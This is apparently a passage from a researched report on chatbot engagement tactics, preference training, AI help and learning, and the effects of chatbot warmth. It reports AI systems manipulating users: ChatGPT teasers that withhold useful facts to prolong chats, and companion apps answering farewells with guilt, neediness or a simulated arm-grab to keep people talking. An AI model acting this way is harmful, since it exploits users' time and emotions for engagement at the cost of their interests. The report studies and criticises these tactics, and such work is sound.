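A chatbot can also leave extras out of a reply and offer them at the end. A closing offer is an unrequested proposal, question or teaser that invites another message. Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a week in Iceland. The reply might end with "I can split this into hand luggage and checked bags." This is a specific next step that takes a few seconds to read and could save the traveler some work. "Is there anything else you'd like to know?" is a generic question that would fit any reply. It adds nothing, since the traveler could already type another message. "There's one item almost everyone forgets. Want to know what it is?" is a teaser. It leaves the traveler with a worse list, even though naming the item (swimwear, for the hot springs) would have taken fewer words.

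Offering extra material instead of including it is often sensible. If one traveler in five wants a 300-word itinerary, offering it spares the other four from scrolling past it. That reason doesn't apply to the teaser, which holds back something short that nearly everyone who asked for the list would want.

### ChatGPT's teasers

In 2025 journalists began to call these offers "chatbait". Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* gives examples such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?" and "Want me to check back tomorrow with an update?" Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lila Shroff for *The Atlantic*, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last, though a user with a headache would presumably want the quickest one first.

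The wording then seems to have changed. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 11, 2026) reported that the "Would you like" questions had gone, based on its writer's return to ChatGPT after some months away. Five days later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Perhaps a new form of the same habit had replaced the old questions, much as correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen another.

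According to a summary on the news site Particle.news, users on Reddit and other forums had complained that the endings were annoying and designed to keep them chatting, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. A rater who sees "If you want, I can turn this into a checklist" once has little reason to mind, but someone who reads a similar line forty times a week may come to hate it. Ratings of single replies can't capture irritation that comes from repetition, even if every rating is honest.

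OpenAI's entry doesn't give figures for how often the endings appeared before or after the update. Its list also includes both "You'll never believe", which nearly always introduces a teaser, and "If you want", which can just as easily introduce a useful next step. A model that simply avoided "If you want" would lose some good offers and could still write teasers using other phrases.

### Where the habit comes from

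The release notes don't explain how ChatGPT came to make these offers, so any explanation is conjecture. Raters could have favored them because an offer seems attentive, and a rater can give credit for a promised checklist without seeing whether it is any good. The preference wouldn't need to be strong. If raters chose the reply with an offer 55% of the time, ideal training with a β of 0.1 would raise the share of replies with offers from 10% to 45%. But raters might equally dislike the offers, since a generic question is padding, and people generally rejected padding when little else differed between two replies.

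Teasers are harder to explain this way, because a rater should prefer a reply that names the forgotten item over one that only hints at it. But if neither reply names the item, the one that hints at it may look better informed.

Tom's Guide blames the companies' interest in engagement, saying that longer conversations supply more training data and improve retention figures. It presents no evidence that any company trained a chatbot to tease for these reasons. The incentive is also weaker for an assistant sold by monthly subscription, since each extra reply costs money to generate and brings in no extra fee. OpenAI's own advertising is mixed evidence. That same month it promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth", which fits poorly with wanting longer conversations. A company could still produce teasers unintentionally by training on signs of engagement.

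The offers could also come from a written instruction. Developers give a chatbot a system prompt, a text it receives before the user's first message, and a line asking it to be proactive could produce an offer after every answer. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model's default personality more conversational. A bad instruction is much easier to remove than a preference that thousands of ratings have trained into the model.

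The habit may also come from imitation. Customer service agents end their messages with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", and writers of web articles hint at what the next paragraph will say. A model that learned from such text, or from example dialogues written by another chatbot, could repeat the pattern even if no one rewarded the model for it.

These explanations can all be partly true. To isolate the human raters' contribution, researchers could ask people to compare versions of one reply with a specific offer, a generic question, a teaser or no added ending, plus a version that includes the fact the teaser withholds. If people preferred the version with the fact to the teaser, and the version with no added ending to the generic question, their ratings would be unlikely to explain why chatbots use teasers or generic questions. Researchers would need to test AI judges separately.

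### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Experimental evidence of how such lines affect people comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did.

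The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user of six apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's answer. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The answers were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative answers in 200 attempts, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

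Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so the contrast fits the theory that commercial pressure is to blame. The other five apps fit it less well. Chai carried advertising but had the lowest rate of the five, well below Replika, which had none. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly picked popular characters, so some of the clinging may have been role-play.

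To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. A message then told them their time was up and they should choose a farewell to send. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines that the researchers had found in the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

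| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Continued out of curiosity | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 98 | 3.60 | 100% | 4% |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 | 13% | 33% |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.46 | 24% | 11% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 11% | 6% |
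| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 2% | 21% |

The last two columns come from a sample of people who sent at least one more message, about 50 for each manipulative line.

Every manipulative line kept people in the conversation longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper reports that engagement increased up to 14-fold, a ratio that is large partly because so few people wrote anything after a polite goodbye. The most effective line added about 80 seconds and three or four messages of roughly five words each.

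In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines. Enjoyment did not account for the extra messages, and guilt explained none of these effects. Among the people who replied, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. One participant offered to talk again after 8 p.m. A message count gives "You can't stop me" the same weight as a question the user wanted to ask.

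In a final experiment, the manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Coercive or needy wording had the worst effects. According to a Harvard summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting if they suspected manipulation. A count of messages from the same evening would not show the increase in people's intention to leave for good.

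The "one more thing" line is the closest to ChatGPT's teasers. It drew the most messages and the fewest negative reactions, so a developer who watched for angry replies would probably notice the line about grabbing the user's arm long before the teaser.

The comparison with ChatGPT has limits. Users of an assistant rarely announce that they are leaving, and a closing offer after an ordinary answer doesn't override a stated wish to stop. The participants had also chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. People with a long attachment might respond differently, perhaps by feeling the guilt that was missing here. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes an earlier study in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

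### Teaching a judge to recognize a hook

Developers who want to discourage such endings need a way to detect them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, built a test that covers nine unwanted social behaviors, including flattery and claims to have feelings. One is the engagement hook, an unrequested tactic for prolonging the chat, bringing the user back later or making them emotionally dependent. The test uses 969 opening messages, a third of them from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from such messages. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each model's reply for the behaviors that the message tends to provoke.

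Under the judge's instructions, cliffhangers, "I'm always here for you" and "Try it and let me know!" all count as hooks. Invitations to return that are tied to a concrete task don't count, but the two are hard to tell apart. If someone is fixing a dripping tap, "Try it and let me know" may be useful, because the next step depends on whether the tap still drips.

Across 26 models, the judge found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. The researchers had selected messages that led earlier models to misbehave, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason before answering barely changed its rate, which was 36.3% without reasoning and 34.1% with the largest allowance.

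The choice of judge mattered more. GPT-5.4 flagged hooks in 79.3% of the same replies. In a small check of 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed about hooks 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's labels matched the annotators' in 82.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4's in only 57.5%. A developer who penalized every ending GPT-5.4 flagged would therefore also train the model to avoid many endings that people consider harmless.

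Hooks also appear inconsistently. When the researchers slightly reworded a user's message and generated a new reply, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other behavior. Whether a user gets a hook may therefore depend on small differences in wording, so developers need to test many versions of a request before concluding they have fixed the problem.

Hooks were also common later in conversations. Huang and colleagues collected real exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations but a later one did. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they confirmed, by far the largest group. Checking only first replies would have missed all of these conversations. The researchers don't claim that any single hook harms a user, and measuring harm would require following people over time.

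### Suggestions people can use

Some people do need help with what to ask next, because someone new to a subject may not know that a follow-up question exists, let alone how to phrase it. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) cites a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India where most of the questions users asked were suggested ones. It also cites web search research in which people preferred suggestions that anticipated their next step to ones that were merely relevant. By that standard, the offer to sort the packing list by bag is better than an offer to explain the history of Reykjavik.

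Their own chatbot, which answered questions on any subject, had much less success with suggestions. Each reply came with a button that showed follow-up questions. Of 96 users, 41 pressed it at least once, and when suggestions were available, people chose one as their next action only 4.3% of the time. When users did ask to see the suggestions, they selected at least one in 64% of cases. The extra tap probably put many people off, and eight heavy users produced more than 80% of all queries, so the figures are weak evidence about chatbots in general. The button is better than a closing sentence for people who don't want suggestions, because it gives them nothing extra to read.

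A 12-word closing offer takes about 2.8 seconds to read at the 230 milliseconds per word estimated earlier. If users accepted it 4.3% of the time, each acceptance would have to save about 64 seconds to make up for the time everyone spends reading it. An offer to reformat a long table might easily save that much, but "Let me know if you have any other questions" saves nobody any time.

Eltigani and colleagues also tested reminders, which resemble an offer to "check back tomorrow". For nearly two months, their chatbot sent everyone a popular question each day. About twice as many people used the chatbot on days with a message, although the researchers hadn't chosen the days at random. In the 24 hours after a message, 56% of sessions began with something the chatbot had suggested, compared with about 16% at other times, so the extra visits were largely to look at what it had sent. Among 47 users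 with a longer history, 33 had their last session during the period of daily messages. The reminders therefore don't seem to have created a lasting habit, although the novelty may have worn off.

Prominent suggestions may also make people less critical, because being able to move easily to the next question gives them less reason to check the last answer. Eltigani and colleagues cite an experiment in which suggestion buttons made users more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. In their own sample, about 9% of the chatbot's answers were unacceptable, and users showed no sign of doubt about nearly two-thirds of those.

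### What a "yes" means

Suppose someone asks how to adapt a cake recipe for a larger tin. One reply gives the new quantities and the longer baking time, then offers a shopping list, which the user accepts and takes to the shop. Another gives only the quantities and ends by hinting at the mistake that ruins most large cakes. The user learns that a larger cake needs longer in the oven only after saying yes.

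The two records look alike, with an offer, an acceptance and perhaps a thumbs-up at the end, even though the extra message gave the first user something new and gave the second what the original answer should have contained. A third user might get the quantities and the baking time in one reply and start baking. If the developer counts messages, this user looks the least engaged of the three, and a system trained on such counts would learn to avoid the reply that served them best.

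Acceptance rates alone can't show whether an offer is useful, since people accept teasers because the reply has left something out. Ignored offers are just as hard to interpret, because the user may have everything they need or may be tired of being asked.

A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users to get the offer, the offered material in the first reply, or neither, then comparing how many finished their task and how long they took. If users who got the baking time in the first reply made as many good cakes with fewer messages, offering it separately only prolonged the conversation. The result might differ for the shopping list, because most people asking about a cake tin already have flour.

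## Finished answers instead of questions or teaching

The person baking a larger cake is best served by a complete answer in the first reply, because the request is clear and the person just wants to make the cake. Other requests are too vague to answer well without asking a question first. Some users also want to learn how to do a task, and a hint may teach them more than a solution. But a question or a hint looks less helpful than a finished answer to someone comparing two replies, so ratings of single replies may discourage chatbots from offering either.

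### What a question is worth

Suppose a chatbot has a 40% chance of misunderstanding a request if it answers at once, and a 5% chance if it asks a question first. A misunderstanding costs the user five minutes, and answering the question takes 20 seconds. Answering at once then wastes two minutes on average (0.4 × 300 seconds), while asking costs 35 seconds (20 + 0.05 × 300). In general, asking saves time when

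k < (f₀ − f₁) × L

where k is the time the question takes, f₀ and f₁ are the chances of failure without and with the question, and L is the time lost to a failure. If the user only wants an email subject line and a bad one costs ten seconds, the question takes 20 seconds to save 3.5.

As with the two laptop replies, a rater sees that the question delays the answer but not how it helps a turn later. The immediate answer has a 60% chance of being what the user wanted, while the question contains no answer. Raters who didn't write the prompt may not notice that it is ambiguous. Longer conversations in the data don't help if annotators judge only the assistant's last message, as they did for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with ratings from more than 6,400 people.

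AI judges may have the same preference. In the comparison described earlier, the judge scored lists of possible answers to underspecified requests well above clarifying questions.

### Fewer checks for understanding

The best-known evidence that preference training discourages questions is now mainly of historical interest. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three ways people make sure they understand each other: clarifying what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what was said. They took 300 conversations between people, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write a message for each of the expert's turns, given the conversation so far.

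On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain one of these three acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1%, and GPT-3.5 never did. The overall figure also counts acknowledgments such as "I see", and omitting one of those matters less than failing to ask whether someone is in danger.

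To find the cause, the researchers trained a small open model. Training on example dialogues had no clear effect on whether the model used these acts where people did. Further training on preferences with DPO steadily worsened the match. In another family of models, trained on human ratings, the acts became 7.0% less common after PPO and 12.1% less common after DPO.

The preference data for the small model came from an AI model, and 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. A reply with a question was therefore preferred about 43% of the time. By the formula for ideal training, with a β of 0.1, a preference of that size would cut the share of replies with questions from 15% to about 1%. This estimate assumes that the questions caused the difference, which the data can't show. The search also counted every question, including generic closing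 offers that users don't need.

Getting a chatbot to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right moment. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate. But the timing of those questions matched people's only slightly better than before.

Newer models can misread what the user meant or take too many turns to work it out. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues, giving points for working out the user's meaning and subtracting points for every extra turn. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted less. K2-Think V2 worked out the user's meaning fairly often, but it took so many turns that its score was strongly negative. The benchmark compares finished models, so it doesn't show how preference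 training affected them. Developers can now train models to ask questions by rewarding them for how the conversation turns out.

### Better practice, worse exams

A finished answer can be exactly what the user requested and still harm a user who needed to learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

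In the fall of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted toward the students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice:

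- Books and notes only.
- A plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with instructions to help with the problem and follow the student's requests.
- A tutoring version of the same chatbot, with instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give hints in small steps and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the scores. The score for each of the two chatbots is the books-only average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

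| Average score | Books and notes only | Plain chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores practically unchanged, so students learned no more from it than from their books.

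The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times and asked "What is the answer?" But its wrong answers don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. Most of its mistakes were errors of reasoning, and students did no worse on exam problems that matched the ones it had reasoned about badly. They seem to have copied the answers without following them closely enough to be misled. Students using the plain chatbot usually started a problem by pasting it in or asking for the answer. By the fourth session, students using the tutoring version most often started with their own attempt.

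The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed, so the hints may not explain the whole gap between them. Students also took the exam right after practicing, so their scores are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

After each exam, before the papers were graded, students answered a survey. Those with the plain chatbot rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the books-only group rated theirs. Those with the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the books-only group. They also considered the practice more useful, and were willing to give up 3.7 more minutes of exam time for AI help than the books-only group was, compared with 2.2 more minutes for students with the plain chatbot.

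So withholding answers didn't make the tutoring version unpopular, and students rating the whole session would probably have preferred it to the plain one. Their ratings would also have made both chatbots look better than the exam results did. But no student chose between a hint and a full solution side by side, as raters do, and in that comparison the solution might well win.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

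Adults learning on the job may be more careful than teenagers preparing for an exam. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

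According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, since some participants spent many minutes writing messages to the assistant, and the difference could be due to chance. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

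The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
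| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more with any approach. Still, the last two rows suggest that users can learn when given a finished answer if they go on to study it.

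Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers had some idea of the difference in learning. Those without AI reported learning more, though both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. Asking about learning would therefore have revealed a drawback that asking about enjoyment would not, much as it did in Hall and Hart's experiment with agreeable chatbots.

### When AI help does and doesn't teach

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar harm after about ten minutes of use. In the better controlled of its two experiments with fractions, 585 people, some of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar, worked on 11 problems and then three more without AI. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three, while those who had never had it solved 77%. In an experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and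 people who had used AI also skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

In the fractions experiment, 61% of people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and lost access to the AI without warning, so some of the drop may be due to annoyance or lost momentum rather than lost skill.

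Other trials have found that ordinary chatbots help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and enjoyed the work more. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains on the test. Those who had it draft their essays wrote somewhat better essays at first, but the improvement was gone a week later, when they wrote without it.

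The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. People learn to solve equations by solving them, so a chatbot that supplies the solution takes away the practice. Someone reading about gene editing mostly needs the facts and a clear explanation of how they fit together, which a chatbot can provide. Other results are also mixed. Among the trials reviewed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, dental students who used ChatGPT for an assignment did better on an unannounced exam than those who searched the literature. In another trial, neither unrestricted AI nor a guided version changed exam scores.

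It is also unclear whether a good tutor must hold back answers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers some tools that kept the solution from students and others that explained homework questions on demand, so an average over all of them doesn't show which approach worked.

The longer-term evidence is more worrying but less secure. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months, comparing changes in results among students who started using AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full drop in entrance exam scores took about two years to appear. The students were not assigned to use AI, and some may have turned to it because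 they were already starting to struggle. According to The Decoder, students often took the effort of working alone as a sign that they were learning badly. If so, their ratings of a study session could favor the tool that taught them least.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that early access to AI in a university course on mathematical proofs raised homework scores but made no significant difference on the next exam, so homework scores alone would have made the tool look effective.

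### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge AI help when they only want to get the work done. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers worked with one of seven language models, through either chat or automatic code suggestions. Models that scored better on standard coding tests generally made programmers more productive, but how much programmers liked the help did not correlate with how well they performed. A developer who chose a model by user preference could therefore have chosen one that helped users less.

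In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown probably no longer holds. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, starting in August 2025. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

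METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also made recruitment harder. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

So the first trial is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers, but it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. They aren't always wrong, since *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Both trials compared AI with no AI, so they don't test whether finished answers in particular cause people to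 overestimate the benefit.

### Users who only want the result

Most people who ask a chatbot to translate a Portuguese menu want the translation rather than a language lesson, so a rater who prefers the translation to a hint is right. The programmers who pasted in code for the Trio library were the fastest group and scored 39% on the quiz, but they lost little if they never needed the library again.

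Whether a skill is worth learning depends partly on how often the person will use it. If learning to write a spreadsheet formula takes 15 minutes longer than getting one from a chatbot, and knowing how saves two minutes each time, learning saves time overall after eight uses. Someone who needs the formula only once a year is better off getting it from the chatbot.

This calculation leaves out the fact that people who can't do a task are less able to notice when the chatbot has done it badly, which is why Shen and Tamkin worry about programmers losing the ability to find errors. This problem matters less as models make fewer mistakes, but it won't disappear while people remain responsible for the work. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some skills are needed for learning others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can handle fractions, but a child who never understands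 them will have trouble with algebra.

A finished product can also disappoint someone who wanted exactly that, as when people send a ready-made personal message and later regret it.

The same request can come from users with different needs. "Find the equation of the line through these two points" could be from a student who needs to learn the method or from a parent who only needs the answer to check the student's homework. The chatbot could ask which, but a rater who sees only that reply may prefer the equation. A separate study mode avoids the extra turn, but students have to switch it on, and those most tempted to copy may be the least likely to do so.

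### What to measure

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask users about their goal before the conversation, because people who have just received a good answer may decide that an answer was all they wanted. They could then randomly assign users to get a solution, a solution with an explanation, or a hint, all based on the same correct working. Most trials so far have compared AI with no AI or changed several chatbot features at once.

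For people who only wanted the result, the researchers could measure how long the task took and whether the result was right. They could also plant an error in some of the solutions and count how many people noticed. For those who wanted to learn, the main measure would be how well they solved a similar problem a week later without AI. If learners who got the explained solution did as well as those who got the hint, there would be no reason to make learners wait for the answer.

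Clarifying questions need a different comparison. Researchers could again randomize whether the chatbot answers at once or asks a question first, then measure how long each user takes to get a usable result, counting those who give up. The test should include many clear requests, because otherwise a chatbot that always asked a question would score very well.

Developers can't get the same information from ordinary usage records. A user who asks for the same spreadsheet formula every Monday may be a student who isn't learning it or an accountant who has sensibly decided not to memorize it.

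## Warmth and emotional closeness

A chatbot is warm when it shows the user care, affection or interest, which it can do without agreeing with them. If someone has just failed a driving test, a chatbot can acknowledge that failing hurts, as a good driving instructor would. It can also act like a friend with a life of its own, saying that it once failed a test too or that it has missed the user. Companion apps that beg users not to log off are an extreme example of this second form. Many studies combine these forms with each other and with agreement, so their results depend on what the chatbot did.

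### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the second form, which they call relationship-seeking, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. This form includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, increasingly personal disclosures and signs of being invested in the user.

To control it precisely, they changed the model's internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. At one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, v, called a steering vector, multiplied by a strength λ (lambda). If h is the original list, the steered model uses

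h + λv

They found v by training on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one that kept its distance. At each step, the training chose d as +1 or −1 at random, added dv to the model's numbers, and minimized

−ln σ(0.1 × d × [change in ln P(seeking reply) − change in ln P(distant reply)])

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding the resulting v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

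In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering setting λ rose, while its coherence barely changed. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as "act more like a tool", the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while models given their manner through written instructions shifted by about 4 points.

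However, the vector also changed how much the model agreed with users. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The main trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but some of their results could still be due to flattery.

### A month of weekday conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to conversations about either personal matters or government policy, and to a model that either did or didn't remember earlier sessions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and, about a month later, answered a survey.

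The table compares the friendlier versions (λ above zero) with the colder ones (λ below zero). Scores are out of 100 except in the last two rows, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Average lead of the friendlier versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
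| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for friendlier ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for friendlier ones |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Lead measured at the end only |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Lead measured at the end only |

The friendlier versions still led in engagement ratings a month later, but by much less than after the first conversation. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. At that rate, the lead would have vanished after about 11 more sessions, though the trends may not have continued in a straight line. The friendlier versions had no lead in helpfulness ratings, unlike the sycophantic chatbots in the three-week trial.

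Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower for the friendliest version (λ = 1). Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

The researchers interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. People can keep wanting an experience they enjoy less and less. By the end of the month, people with the friendlier versions scored 5.8 points higher, out of 100, on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-conversation trial, friendliness had no significant effect on this inclination.

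About 23% of participants came to like the model less but felt sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. The estimate rises to one in every 11 when the friendlier version is used for personal conversations and the colder one for policy debates.

This is weak evidence of dependence. The measure of sadness was a single survey statement, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the rate did not differ significantly between the friendlier and colder versions. The researchers paid people to take part, so the trial can't show who would have kept using the model unpaid.

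The health results are more certain. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect of friendliness were −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 SD for social health, which rule out even a small effect of 0.2 SD in either direction. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a friendlier version, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

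The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy. Those who debated policy ended up better off than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed personal matters ended up about the same. Personal conversations may therefore have done no direct harm but taken up time that people could have spent better. But the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

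### Heavy use and companion apps

Kirk and colleagues compared versions of one chatbot, which doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. It also says little about people who choose to talk to one for hours. Three other studies cover parts of these questions:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people used ChatGPT every day.
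- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared the companion app Replika with word games.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart.

| Study | Participants | Length | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text or one of two voices, and the kind of topic |
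| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 21 days | Replika or word games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, of whom 439 answered again | About 12 months | Nothing |

According to MIT Media Lab, the ChatGPT trial was designed to find the effects of features such as the model's personality. Its best-known result, though, concerns how long participants used ChatGPT. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Because participants chose how long to spend instead of being randomly assigned an amount, this result doesn't give good grounds for saying that heavy use caused these problems. It may have, but people whose month was going badly may also have turned to ChatGPT more.

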